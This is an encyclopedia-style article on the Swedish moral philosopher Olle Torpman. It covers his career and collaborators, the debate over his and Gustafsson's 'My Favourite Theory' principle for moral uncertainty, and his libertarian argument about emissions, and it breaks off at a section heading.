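# Olle Torpman: career and work in moral philosophy and climate ethics

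## Training, posts and collaborators

Olle Torpman is a Swedish moral philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He took a doctorate at Stockholm University in 2016 with a thesis on libertarianism and climate change. Most of his work since then has been on climate ethics: how to divide the emissions the atmosphere can still take, who should take responsibility for the emissions of people who have died, and what people with quite different political views should conclude about climate change. He has also written on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

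Swedish universities divide philosophy into theoretical philosophy, which covers logic, language and knowledge, and practical philosophy, which covers how people ought to act, what is valuable and how societies should be organised. Torpman's subject is practical philosophy. Research on moral uncertainty, one of its younger branches, examines what a person should do when they have some credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) in more than one moral theory and the theories disagree. A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right or permitted and why. Climate ethics studies what people and states owe one another, and those not yet born, in view of climate change. Population ethics studies how to judge acts that affect who will exist and how many. Climate ethics and population ethics overlap because the number of people affects emissions, and climate policy can affect who comes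 into existence.

In the doctoral thesis *Libertarianism and Climate Change* (2016), Torpman considers why climate change should need ethics at all. The natural sciences can establish what causes the warming and what various measures would do about it, but purely descriptive premises don't entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. Torpman adds that if science alone could give the answer, the world would presumably have a solution by now. This argument is weaker, because governments can fail to act on an answer they accept.

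### A thesis that changed subject

Torpman began doctoral studies in 2009 and defended the thesis on 26 May 2016. The first supervisors were Jonas Olson and Gustaf Arrhenius. Olson works mainly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, and is now a professor at Stockholm, according to Stockholms universitet's *Jonas Olson*. Arrhenius is best known for work on obligations to future generations and on democratic theory, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Gustaf Arrhenius*, and directs the institute, where Torpman now works.

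Björn Eriksson and Torbjörn Tännsjö took over as the final supervisors. Torpman does not say when, but he credits his previous two supervisors with preparing him for the intense work that came with Eriksson and Tännsjö. Tännsjö held the chair in practical philosophy and had defended hedonistic utilitarianism at book length, according to the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's *Torbjörn Tännsjö*. On that theory, the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Tännsjö, a leading utilitarian, therefore helped to supervise a thesis about libertarianism, a theory on which people own themselves and have rights against interference, and those rights determine which acts are right.

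Torpman turned to libertarianism, the subject of his dissertation, after four years of work on other topics. According to the preface, his draft by then was "nothing but a mishmash of notes" on moral uncertainty, what utilitarians should think about climate change, subjectivism in ethics, environmental pragmatism, and how much it matters that humanity survives. He was seriously considering giving up. In October 2013 Daniel Ramöller, a friend and fellow doctoral student, mentioned a graduate course on libertarianism at Lund University, taught by Marcus Agnafors. On the day they were due to leave, a technical fault trapped Torpman in the Stockholm subway, and he reached the platform as the train to Lund was leaving with Ramöller on board. Torpman decided to drop the course, but Ramöller talked him out of it over the phone. Torpman thinks that without the call he would most likely not have written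 a dissertation on libertarianism, and perhaps not have written one at all.

The story can make the break look cleaner than it was. Climate change was already among the topics in the notes, and in 2014 Torpman reviewed the philosopher John Broome's *Climate Matters*, a book on the ethics of warming, for *Theoria*. At Lund he gained a single theory to apply to a problem he was already working on. The new plan progressed quickly, and a full draft went before a final seminar in Uppsala in December 2015, a little over two years after the course.

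In the preface, Torpman thanks Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza for support on "my excluded work on moral uncertainty", but does not explain why it was excluded. Part of that line of work had already appeared in a 2014 article with Gustafsson, which defends acting on the moral theory one finds most credible. He returned to the subject some time after June 2018 with a talk on comparing moral theories, according to Stockholm University's *Higher seminar in practical philosophy*, a list of the department's research seminars. He still gives moral uncertainty as a specialism in his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.

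### Between Stockholm and the agricultural university

The Institute's staff page lists no post for Torpman in the roughly two years between his thesis defence and his assistant professorship at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU), which ran from 2018 to 2021. He was still around the philosophy department in Stockholm. The seminar list has "Stockholm" after his name for a talk on dividing emissions equally, given before the summer of 2018, and for later talks. He had taught first-year courses at Stockholm, Södertörn and Uppsala as a doctoral student, so he may have taught for part of the gap, but no record establishes what post he held or on what terms.

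Stockholm University's Baltic Sea Centre introduced Torpman as a researcher in the university's philosophy department when he published an opinion article for the centre, *The Baltic Sea problem*, on 2 October 2018. Unless that introduction was out of date, either his SLU post began late that year or the two affiliations overlapped.

The article is fairly typical of Torpman's writing for a general audience. He argues that everyone knows roughly what the Baltic needs, which is less fishing, less fertiliser and less rubbish in the water. But no country can fix the sea alone, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The measures would also affect industries unevenly, since a strict fishing ban would hit one and a ban on nitrogen and phosphorus emissions another. Torpman thinks both problems stem from a conflict of values, for instance between the freedom of companies to run their own affairs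 and the well-being of future generations. He proposes discussing that conflict openly, so that parties that disagree about immigration or pensions can discover that they need not disagree about the sea.

But Torpman also holds that nobody stands to lose in the long run from a healthy Baltic. If so, much of the disagreement is about who pays in the meantime, and countries could negotiate that without first examining their deepest values. He partly concedes this when he says that full agreement on ethics is unnecessary. He wants the discussion because it would show where compromises are possible, which is a more modest claim than the article's opening suggests.

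Torpman's research and teaching at SLU covered animals as well as the environment. He and Helena Röcklinsberg, an SLU colleague he had thanked in his thesis, wrote a 2021 paper on giving animals direct consideration in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, 2023). In *Are animals needed for food supply, efficient resource use, and sustainable cropping*, Torpman and Röös (2024) examined the arguments that livestock farming is necessary to feed a growing population, uses land and biomass that would otherwise go to waste, supplies manure that crops need, and improves crop rotations by adding perennial forage. They concluded that the arguments either fail or hold only with qualifications.

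### A textbook and a government committee

Torpman has also published a textbook on environmental ethics. He mentions it on the staff page without a title or year, and his PhilPeople profile does not list it.

On the same page, Torpman briefly mentions working as an expert for Miljömålsberedningen, Sweden's parliamentary committee on environmental objectives. The government set up the committee in July 2010 to propose ways of reaching the country's environmental goals. According to its 2020 report *Havet och människan* ("The sea and humankind"), Torpman was one of 38 experts appointed on 1 December 2019, alongside marine scientists, municipal officials, industry representatives, a fisherman and a chef. The committee was then working on a strategy for conserving the sea and using marine resources sustainably. It submitted its report in December 2020.

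The committee gives no reasons for its choice of experts, so it is unclear whether the Baltic article, published fourteen months before the appointment, played a part. It also does not credit individual experts with particular parts of the report, so readers cannot trace Torpman's influence on the proposals. The role was probably limited to giving advice. In its next report, *Sveriges globala klimatavtryck* (2022), the committee, Miljömålsberedningen, says the experts contributed knowledge but took no part in the members' discussions of the content and proposals.

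The experts for that second inquiry started in June 2021. Torpman was not among them, even though the inquiry's subject, the climate impact of Swedish consumption, was much closer to his research than the sea. His work for the committee therefore seems to have covered only the marine strategy, although neither report gives the date his appointment formally ended.

### The Institute for Futures Studies

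The Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier) does research on large questions about the future, informs decision-makers and takes part in public debate. Its founders expected futures studies to become a separate academic subject. It never did, and philosophers, sociologists, economists, demographers and others now work on shared projects at the Institute, as the director, Arrhenius, explains in its annual report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2021* (2022). The director writes the research programme, and once the board has approved it, the researchers steer the research themselves.

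The Institute gets its money from a basic grant in the state budget and from outside funders, both public and private. In 2021 it ran 50 externally financed projects, which spent 40.1 million kronor on top of the state grant. By 2024 it had grown to 108 employees and 74 projects, with research activity of 74 million kronor, up from 62 million the year before, according to Institutet för framtidsstudier's *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025).

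Torpman and several of his collaborators took part in a programme on climate ethics and future generations. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences, gave it almost 41 million kronor for 2018 to 2023. Its researchers studied what the present generation should do about climate change, given that its choices affect how well future people live, which people will exist, and how many. More than thirty researchers had ties to the programme by 2021.

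Torpman joined the Institute sometime between 2021 and 2024, and no record narrows the date further. The Institute lists him as a programme member for 2021, but the list also includes scholars with posts elsewhere, such as Broome of Oxford, so it doesn't establish when he arrived. On his staff page, Torpman calls SLU his most recent post and describes his research at the Institute in the future tense, so he presumably wrote the text on arrival, in 2021 or later. By 2024 he was starting a large project there on conservative ideology and climate change, funded by Formas, a government research council.

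The Institute for Futures Studies lists Torpman as associate professor of philosophy without naming the university that conferred the title. Stockholm University still shows a short film about his climate research, *Can philosophy help us fight climate change?*, on a page last updated in October 2025, but calls him only "the philosopher Olle Torpman". It is unclear whether he has any formal tie to the university today. He is still publishing on conservatism, with an article on whether there is a conservative ethics (2025) and a review of an anthology on political conservatism (2026), both in the Swedish philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*.

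### Collaborators

Torpman is the sole author of much of his work, including his thesis and most of his papers on emissions. Nearly all of his closest collaborators come from the circle described in the 2016 preface.

Gustafsson, Torpman's co-author on moral uncertainty, was also a member of the climate ethics programme and is now listed among the Institute for Futures Studies' *Affiliated Researchers*. Ramöller, a friend who shared an office with Torpman, steered him towards libertarianism and commented on almost every word of his thesis. Ramöller later wrote his own thesis on the weighing of lives, the question of when benefits to many people can outweigh a loss to a few. He now works mainly on a project called "Conservative climate justice for a sustainable transformation", according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Daniel Ramöller*. From its title, this looks like the project that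 Torpman began in 2024.

Eric Brandstedt and Göran Duus-Otterström are also listed in the preface among the people with whom Torpman had discussed climate and environmental ethics. Brandstedt later co-wrote a 2021 review of the ethics of population policies with Torpman. Duus-Otterström, a political scientist, was one of the climate ethics programme's two deputy leaders and ran its work on climate justice. In 2023 he and Torpman edited a journal issue on climate ethics.

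Tim Campbell took his doctorate at Rutgers University in the United States in 2015 and works on population ethics and personal identity. Within the programme, he set out to weigh the good and bad effects of a larger population on climate change, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Tim Campbell*. He and Torpman edited a volume of working papers in 2023.

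## Acting on the moral theory one finds most credible

My Favourite Theory is the principle that a conscientious person under moral uncertainty chooses an option permitted by the moral theory they find most credible. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Ted Lockhart gave it its slightly mocking name in 2000. Johan Gustafsson and Torpman defended it in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). The paper was part of the work on moral uncertainty that Torpman later left out of his thesis.

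The principle concerns whether someone acts conscientiously, which is different from whether they act rightly. Someone who finds utilitarianism most credible, and follows it, acts wrongly if utilitarianism is false. The principle only implies that they responded properly to their own uncertainty. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory requires.

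### Stakes and exchange rates

The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. In the case that Gustafsson and Torpman discuss as "Different Stakes", a person has a credence of .51 in one theory and .49 in another, and the choice matters far more on the second. With numbers from Gustafsson's later paper, a risky option is worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while a safe option is worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the risky option, which is better by one unit on the first theory but worse by three on the second, in which the person is almost as confident.

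The main rival principle is that people should maximise expected moral value, which is the sum of an option's values on each theory, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. The risky option has an expected value of .51 × 5 + .49 × 1 = 3.04 and the safe option has 4, so people should choose the safe one under this principle.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that this sum needs an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake on different theories. Moral theories typically don't specify how to convert their units into those of other theories. An example in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) shows that the choice of conversion can change which option has the higher expected value. A lottery winner has a credence of .4 in an impartial theory, on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives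 is worth 10. They have a credence of .6 in a family-centred theory, on which the same gifts are worth 40 and 60. Giving to the charity has an expected value of 424, against 40 for giving to relatives. If both figures on the family-centred theory are multiplied by 100, that theory still ranks the gifts the same way, and the ratios between its value differences don't change, but giving to relatives now has the higher expected value, 3,604 against 2,800. Without a reason to prefer one scale, the claim that more is at stake on the impartial theory has no clear meaning.

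Philosophers have proposed several ways to fix the rate, and Gustafsson and Torpman reject three of them. Lockhart's method treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This does not help the objector in Different Stakes. With only two options, the gap between them becomes one unit on each theory, so the risky option, which is better on the more credible theory, wins by .51 to .49. With more options, the rate depends on which options are available. Suppose the person also has a third option, worth −5 on the first theory and 1 on the second. They have no reason to take it, because it is no better than the risky option on either theory. But adding it widens the first theory's range from one unit to ten. The risky option's advantage on that theory shrinks to a tenth of a unit, and the safe option now wins by .949 to .51.

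Andrew Sepielli's method measures the difference in value between two acts by the difference in how much blame they would deserve. But people who disagree about value can also disagree about blame. Some utilitarians judge blaming by its effects, as they do any other act, and on their view the right amount of blame is a poor measure of how bad the original act was.

Jacob Ross's method compares moral theories by finding common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the general approach with someone torn between a theory that values only welfare and one that values welfare and beauty, where it is natural to give a unit of welfare the same value on both theories. The approach is little help to someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, however, and comparing theories in pairs can produce rates that contradict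 one another. Gustafsson and Torpman's counterexample has three theories, with a unit on the third worth two on the first (u3 = 2u1), a unit on the first worth two on the second (u1 = 2u2), and a unit on the second worth two on the third (u2 = 2u3). Substituting gives u1 = 2u2 = 4u3 = 8u1, which is possible only if every unit is zero.

The counterexample rules out common ground as a general method, but it does not show that every comparison is arbitrary. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) describes a case where the comparison looks easy. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug. She can cure a man, cure two chimpanzees, or split the drug, which would leave the man 99 per cent cured and each chimpanzee half cured. She is equally confident in a theory on which chimpanzees do not matter and one on which their welfare matters as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug is worth 99 instead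 of 100 on the first theory and 199 instead of 200 on the second, while a wrong guess about the chimpanzees loses at least 100. Surely she should split it. But splitting is slightly suboptimal on both theories, so if both require the best option, My Favourite Theory forbids it. The two theories agree on the value of the man's health, so the reply that they have no common scale isn't very convincing here.

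### My Favourite Option and the value pump

One might think that a conscientious person should care how likely an act is to be right, even without comparing stakes. Gustafsson and Torpman consider a case in which the option that the favoured theory permits has only a .2 chance of being right, because the remaining .8 is spread over many theories that are each less credible but all require something else.

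It is tempting to switch to the principle that Gustafsson and Torpman named My Favourite Option, which tells people to choose the option most likely to be right. They object that it leads to a value pump, a series of choices, each prescribed by the principle, that ends in an outcome worse on every theory the person has credence in than one they could have had. MacAskill, who also rejects My Favourite Option, works through a pump of this kind with a character called Ursula:

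| | Ursula's credence | Value of A | Value of A′ | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Theory 2 | 33% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Theory 3 | 34% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Ursula starts with A and can swap it for C. Theories 2 and 3 rank C higher, so C has a 67 per cent chance of being the right choice, and she swaps. She then swaps C for B, which theories 1 and 2 rank higher, and B for A′, which theories 1 and 3 rank higher. She ends up with A′, which is one unit worse than A on all three theories.

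A common response to such pumps is that Ursula should look ahead. If she knows the offers in advance, she can see that taking B will lead her to A′, so her choice at the second step is in effect between C and A′. Theories 2 and 3 rank C higher, so she keeps C and the pump stops after one swap.

MacAskill blocks this escape with a trader who repeats any offer that Ursula refuses, over three rounds. Suppose she takes C in the first round. If she then refuses B, the trader will offer it again in the last round, and she will accept it and end with B. If she takes B in the second round, she will end with A′, which she prefers to B, so she takes it. Suppose instead that she refuses C in the first round. By the same reasoning, she will take C in the second and end with B. Her first choice is therefore between ending with A′ and ending with B, and she accepts the first swap knowing that it leads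 to A′.

My Favourite Theory avoids this problem. Theory 3 is Ursula's favourite and ranks C highest, so she would swap A for C and then refuse every other offer. As long as her credences stay fixed and her favourite theory ranks outcomes consistently, no series of offers can lead her back to an option she has already swapped away. The 2014 paper's main positive argument is that My Favourite Theory gives consistent choices over time without any exchange rate between theories.

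### Ties and the counting of theories

The simple principle needs revising when two theories tie for first place. Suppose John is evenly split between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view. If he may follow either, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, as the first view permits, and punish himself for it on Thursday, as the second permits. The principle is also too permissive when the favourite theory permits every option. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in a theory that permits two options and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids one of them. The principle allows either option, but choosing the one that the second theory forbids risks wrongdoing for no moral gain.

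Gustafsson and Torpman therefore add two conditions, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord restate in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). When several theories tie as most credible, the person must choose an option permitted by one that they have not violated more recently than the others. John has just violated the pro-choice view, so he cannot appeal to it the next day. The second condition rules out an option if some theory requires a different one, unless a theory at least as credible requires the original option. In effect, when the most credible theory permits several options, the person consults the next most credible theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues say that these revisions answered criticisms they had made in discussion and unpublished work, and note that the principle has lost its appealing simplicity.

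A harder problem, which MacAskill credits to Toby Ord, is how to count theories. Sophie has a credence of .6 in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and .4 in a theory that forbids it. My Favourite Theory therefore requires her to kill. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and she splits her credence equally between them. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, at .4 against .3 for each version of utilitarianism, so she must refrain even though she is as confident as before that killing is right.

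Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a principle of fine-grained individuation. A person should count two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if that person is certain that they will never face a situation in which the theories give different prescriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principle more strictly, as requiring that the theories could never disagree. On the original wording, two theories that differ only about life on Mars count as one for someone who is certain they will never have to make a decision about it.

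The principle settles how to count theories, but it divides people's credence very finely. MacAskill's counterexample uses prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Tracy has a credence of .02 in utilitarianism and .01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give the worse off. She must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. All 98 versions require the equal option, but they count as separate theories because they disagree in some rare cases she might face. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite, and My Favourite Theory requires the unequal option, which she is 98 per cent certain is wrong.

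In a footnote to his 2022 paper, Gustafsson still defends the principle against this objection, before rejecting the principle on other grounds. He thinks the objection rests on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is My Favourite Option, which is open to value pumps. A weaker rule, against letting a theory with a tiny credence decide, leads to the same kind of cycles, just as supermajority voting has the same paradoxes as majority voting, though less often. The second idea is that the 98 versions belong together. This requires a non-arbitrary way to group theories, which My Favourite Theory could adopt. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as prioritarianism's weights, might be justified, because arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory.

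MacAskill and colleagues had already replied to an unpublished version of this defence. They deny relying on any rule against almost certain wrongdoing, and they think Susan should split the drug even though she is certain that splitting is wrong. Their reply seems more convincing than the defence. People can find Tracy's instructions absurd without having an alternative general rule. If there is a better way to group theories, the defender of My Favourite Theory needs to provide it.

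Christian Tarsney has suggested grouping theories whose values are comparable, then following the group with the most credence and maximising expected value within it. Tracy would then not have to follow utilitarianism, provided she could compare the 98 versions of prioritarianism with one another. MacAskill and colleagues object that she might be unable to compare any of them, in which case she would still have to follow utilitarianism. Makins gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, arguing that the problem of fixing a scale arises even between versions of prioritarianism that differ only in their weights.

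### Gustafsson's case against the principle

Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of what happens when credences change. Suppose a person has a credence of .5 in each of two theories. They know that a new article contains a strong argument for one of them, but have no idea which. Reading it will raise their credence in the favoured theory to .6. The article's conclusion also determines which choice they face:

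| | If the article favours theory 1 | If the article favours theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option, value on theory 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Risky option, value on theory 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe option, value on either theory | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the article favours, My Favourite Theory then prescribes the risky option, because it is worth 5 instead of 4 on the theory that has just become more credible. The probability that the article favours theory 1 and that theory 1 is true is .5 × .6 = .3. Dividing by the prior probability of theory 1, .5, gives a .6 chance that the article favours theory 1 if that theory is true. Always taking the risky option therefore has an expected value of .6 × 5 + .4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1, while always taking the safe option has a value of 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same on theory 2.

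So the person knows before reading the article that following My Favourite Theory is the worse plan, whichever theory is true. The argument needs no exchange rate between the theories, because it compares 3.4 with 4 within each theory separately. It works whenever the shift in credence is smaller than .25. At .25, the two plans are equally good.

The person first supposes a theory true and then adjusts the chance of what the article will contain, which may look odd. Leaving that chance at .5 would only widen the gap, since the risky plan would then be worth 3. Gustafsson makes the adjustment because a test without it would be too strict. He constructs a case in which such a test would count against maximising expected moral value even when everyone agrees on the exchange rate.

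He also gives a second case that removes the odd link between the article and the choice on offer. The article still shifts credence by .1, but an independent chance event determines whether the risky option is worth 7 on the first theory and 1 on the second, or the reverse. The safe option is worth 6 on both. Following My Favourite Theory now has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

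A defender might appeal to resolute choice, which means adopting a plan at the outset and sticking to it. Before the person reads the article, neither theory permits the plan of always taking the risky option. Theory 1 recommends that option only if the article favours theory 1, and theory 2 recommends it only if the article favours theory 2. A person who chose a plan at that point would therefore avoid the losing one. Gustafsson replies that they would then have to ignore the moral evidence in the article, which hardly seems conscientious, and that nothing about the starting point justifies letting plans made then bind later choices.

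The argument applies to several methods besides My Favourite Theory. My Favourite Option selects the risky option each time, because that option has a .6 chance of being right. The Borda rule does too. For each theory, it scores an option by the number of alternatives it beats minus the number that beat it, and it weights these scores by credence in the theory. Methods that equalise each theory's range or variance across the available options also select the risky option each time. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule and a variance method for theories that cannot be compared directly, so the argument challenges their proposals for such cases.

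These methods could cover more options than those currently available. But if they include every possible option, they run into infinities, since total utilitarianism, for example, has no best possible outcome. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by weighting possible options according to the person's original credences. Gustafsson finds it implausible that past credences should determine what is conscientious now. If the methods include only the options in the whole decision problem, they can reach the safe plan, but choices then depend on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson also rejects. The 2014 rule for ties is in tension with that last objection, because it makes John's choice on Thursday depend on which theory he violated on Wednesday, which in turn depends on what else he could have done then.

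Without exchange rates, a person who has read the article can say only that two theories disagree about the choice and that one is slightly more credible. They seem to have no option but to follow the more credible one, and doing that each time is the losing plan.

Gustafsson tentatively concludes that maximising expected moral value may be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, provided the person keeps the same rate throughout. The article case shows why a fixed rate helps. Let one unit on theory 2 be worth k units on theory 1. If the article favours theory 1, the risky option gains .6 and loses 1.2k in expectation, so it is better only if k is below .5. If the article favours theory 2, the risky option gains .6k and loses 1.2, so it is better only if k is above 2. No single rate meets both conditions, so someone with a fixed rate never follows the losing plan. However,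 an arbitrary number can then decide what they do. Gustafsson also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about which moral theory is true, but admits that this doesn't help people who are unsure.

### The principle since 2022

Torpman does not seem to have published a reply, and there is no sign of whether he still holds the 2014 view.

Other philosophers now cite My Favourite Theory mostly as a view with known faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its neglect of stakes, the possibility that a theory with only a tiny credence decides what to do, and Gustafsson's sequential argument against it. The entry also reports that Gustafsson "recants" the principle. Makins still counts it among the prominent views on moral uncertainty but faults it for ignoring stakes.

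In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd credit My Favourite Theory with one advantage, which is that it can leave a person free to choose between two options. Suppose a person could save five strangers by sacrificing their own legs. Common-sense morality permits the sacrifice without requiring it, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd want people who are confident in that view to keep the choice. My Favourite Theory can permit both options, whereas maximising expected value does so only when they tie. Kaczmarek and Lloyd still think My Favourite Theory faces "several decisive objections", including Gustafsson's. Moreover, only the simple version of the theory has this advantage. Under the 2014 tie-breaking condition, even a small credence in a theory that requires the sacrifice would make it obligatory, because common-sense morality permits either choice.

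The main rival also has serious problems. A theory that posits enormous stakes can dominate the calculation even if the person is almost certain that it is false. Makins calls this swamping, and Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats a closely related problem as inherited from ordinary expected value theory. Such cases give philosophers a reason to keep looking for a method that needs no exchange rates.

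Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant make one recent attempt in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine that each theory has a representative in the person's deliberations, and that these representatives bargain over what to do. In Gustafsson's article case, the representatives seem likely to agree in advance to always take the safe option, since each would give up one unit when its theory is favoured to avoid losing three when it is not. Once the article is out, however, the representative of the favoured theory has a reason to break the agreement. If only a binding earlier agreement can prevent that, defenders of the bargaining approach will have to answer Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice.

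## What libertarian and conservative ethics imply about climate change

Torpman has examined what libertarianism and conservatism, two outlooks whose supporters often resist climate policy, imply about climate change. In both cases he takes the outlook's ethics as given, adds the findings of climate science on emissions and their effects, and derives what its adherents should conclude. If the derivation works, they have reasons to accept the conclusion based on principles they already hold.

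Torpman has to construct a conservative ethical theory before he can work out what it implies about climate change, because conservatives often deny having principles. Libertarian philosophers have already set out their ethics in detail.

### From emissions to violated rights

The 2016 thesis argues against the common assumption that libertarians should favour doing little about climate change. Torpman suspects that libertarians have been passive because they dislike government action and most people think only governments can solve the problem. Yet early libertarians condemned pollution. Murray Rothbard wrote in 1973 that air pollution that injures others is "aggression pure and simple". This is harder to say of one person's greenhouse gases, which, unlike sulphur oxides or radiation, don't seem to injure anyone.

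The theory's central rule is the non-aggression principle, on which an act is permissible if and only if, and because, it violates nobody's rights. An act violates a right if it affects another person's body or property, which libertarians call a boundary-crossing, and that person has not consented to it and nothing else justifies it.

On the first condition, John Broome has estimated that a year's emissions by one person in a rich country shorten people's lives by a few days in total. Torpman does not rely on this figure, because if billions of people each lose a fraction of a second, nobody has lost a few days, and under libertarianism only wrongs to particular people count. But a boundary can be crossed without harm, as when a burglar enters a house and leaves no trace. One person's emissions warm the planet by about half a billionth of a degree, and the gases spread quickly and come into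 contact with other people and their property. Torpman wrongly writes that temperature rises exponentially with greenhouse gases. Warming is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions, but his argument only requires that every unit add some warming.

If boundaries are this sensitive, almost everything people do crosses one. Rothbard later proposed excluding gases that nobody can sense. Torpman replies that this would also excuse injecting a drug into someone who never notices. Eric Mack, another libertarian, excludes minor intrusions that are neither malicious nor wanton, because otherwise people could hardly use what they own. Torpman answers with the case of a bank customer who discovers that, because of a software fault, logging in more than once a week removes a millionth of a dollar from someone else's account. The customer could easily change banks but is too lazy. The loss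 is tiny and unintended, yet Torpman thinks any libertarian should count it as a boundary-crossing.

The example is persuasive partly because the customer could avoid the loss while giving up almost nothing. Mack worries about intrusions that people cannot avoid without giving up most of what they do, and many emissions are more like that. Torpman's answer depends on the second condition, consent.

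Many people object to the high emissions of others. They know that each person's share is harmless alone but that the total threatens them. Some people object even to the emissions that others need to survive, so if every objection counted, all emissions would be infringements. Torpman therefore argues that people who act in a certain way implicitly consent to others doing the same to the same extent. Everyone emits something, so everyone consents to some emissions, but people who emit little do not consent to the far larger emissions of the rich. Using the philosopher Henry Shue's terms, Torpman calls the emissions to which everyone implicitly consents "subsistence emissions" and the rest "luxury emissions," and argues that only luxury emissions infringe on others.

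This seems the weakest step in the argument. Torpman himself says that consent must be voluntary and that people consent implicitly only if they know what they are doing. The emissions people need to stay alive are hardly voluntary, and some of the poorest may never have heard of greenhouse gases. He could instead excuse subsistence emissions because nobody can avoid them, but that would change the limit. The world's lowest emitter sets a limit based on what everyone consents to, whereas a limit based on what people cannot avoid varies with their needs and could allow someone heating a house through a Swedish winter to emit more.

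On the third condition, Torpman finds nothing that justifies luxury emissions. People do not make them in self-defence or to avert a catastrophe. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discussed letting people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation afterwards. Torpman replies that the right to compensation exists to repair violations, so it cannot justify them. In practice, emitters also don't know whom they have affected, and they cannot compensate people who have died.

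Offsetting, which means removing or preventing as much greenhouse gas as one emits, is more promising. A return flight between New York and London emits more than a ton within hours, while offsetting a ton probably takes much longer. The gases reach other people in the meantime, so offsetting does not undo the boundary-crossing, though it may remove their reason for objecting. Torpman concludes that people must either stop their luxury emissions or offset them completely.

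In *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility* (2021), published in *Res Publica*, Torpman makes the same argument but contrasts subsistence emissions with "non-subsistence emissions". The new term fits better because it covers emissions that are hardly luxuries, such as those from an ordinary drive to work. Torpman also states more plainly that offsetting would justify non-subsistence emissions, but adds that most emitters do not offset them.

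### Limits on taking resources

So far the argument has assumed that people own the fuel they burn. Libertarians think that people can come to own unowned things, for instance by mixing their labour with them. Many add a condition that originates with John Locke, who required people to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Torpman goes through six versions of the theory, which differ in what they make of this condition:

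| Version | Limit on taking natural resources | Torpman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean | Leave enough and as good for others | Some people have taken too much, since others cannot meet basic needs |
| Joint-ownership left-libertarian | Everyone must consent | Rules out nearly all large-scale private taking |
| Equal-share left-libertarian | Anyone who takes more than an equally valuable share must return the excess or pay for it | Many past takings are illegitimate |
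| Equal-opportunity left-libertarian | Anyone who takes more than they need for an equal chance of well-being must help those with less | Few people have paid what they owe |
| Nozickean right-libertarian | Nobody may end up worse off than if the resource had stayed in common use | Condemns much taking of forest and land, but not of fossil fuels as such |
| Radical right-libertarian | None beyond the non-aggression principle | Condemns taking that violates rights |

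The libertarian David Schmidtz argues instead that Locke's condition requires people to take scarce resources into private ownership, because owners look after what is theirs. Torpman replies that libertarianism includes no unconditional duties to do anything, so it cannot require this. He adds that many rainforest owners have cut or burned down their forest for cattle or oil palms.

Nozick raised a different problem for Locke's condition. If the last person to take land leaves too little for the next, that person has broken the condition. But then the person before took the last permissible share, which also left someone worse off, and the same reasoning applies to everyone who took land earlier, back to the first person. Torpman thinks Locke's condition may avoid this problem, because Locke may have meant only that others must have enough to use, not enough to own. Earlier taking can also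 make new resources available, as when industry made deep-water drilling possible.

The six versions differ more than the overall conclusion suggests. On Nozick's view, extracting oil does not in itself make anyone worse off, because nobody needs oil in the ground to live well. Radical right-libertarians can object only to how companies extract it. Torpman cites a United Nations report on contamination in the Niger Delta and Amnesty International's accounts of governments building pipelines and mines on or near indigenous land without consent. Past theft also matters, because on the labour-mixing theory someone who builds a house with a stolen hammer co-owns the house with the hammer's owner. But a company that drills cleanly, on land and with equipment it rightfully owns, has done nothing wrong until someone burns the oil. The right-libertarian case therefore depends mostly on the argument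 about emissions.

### Risk, self-defence and government

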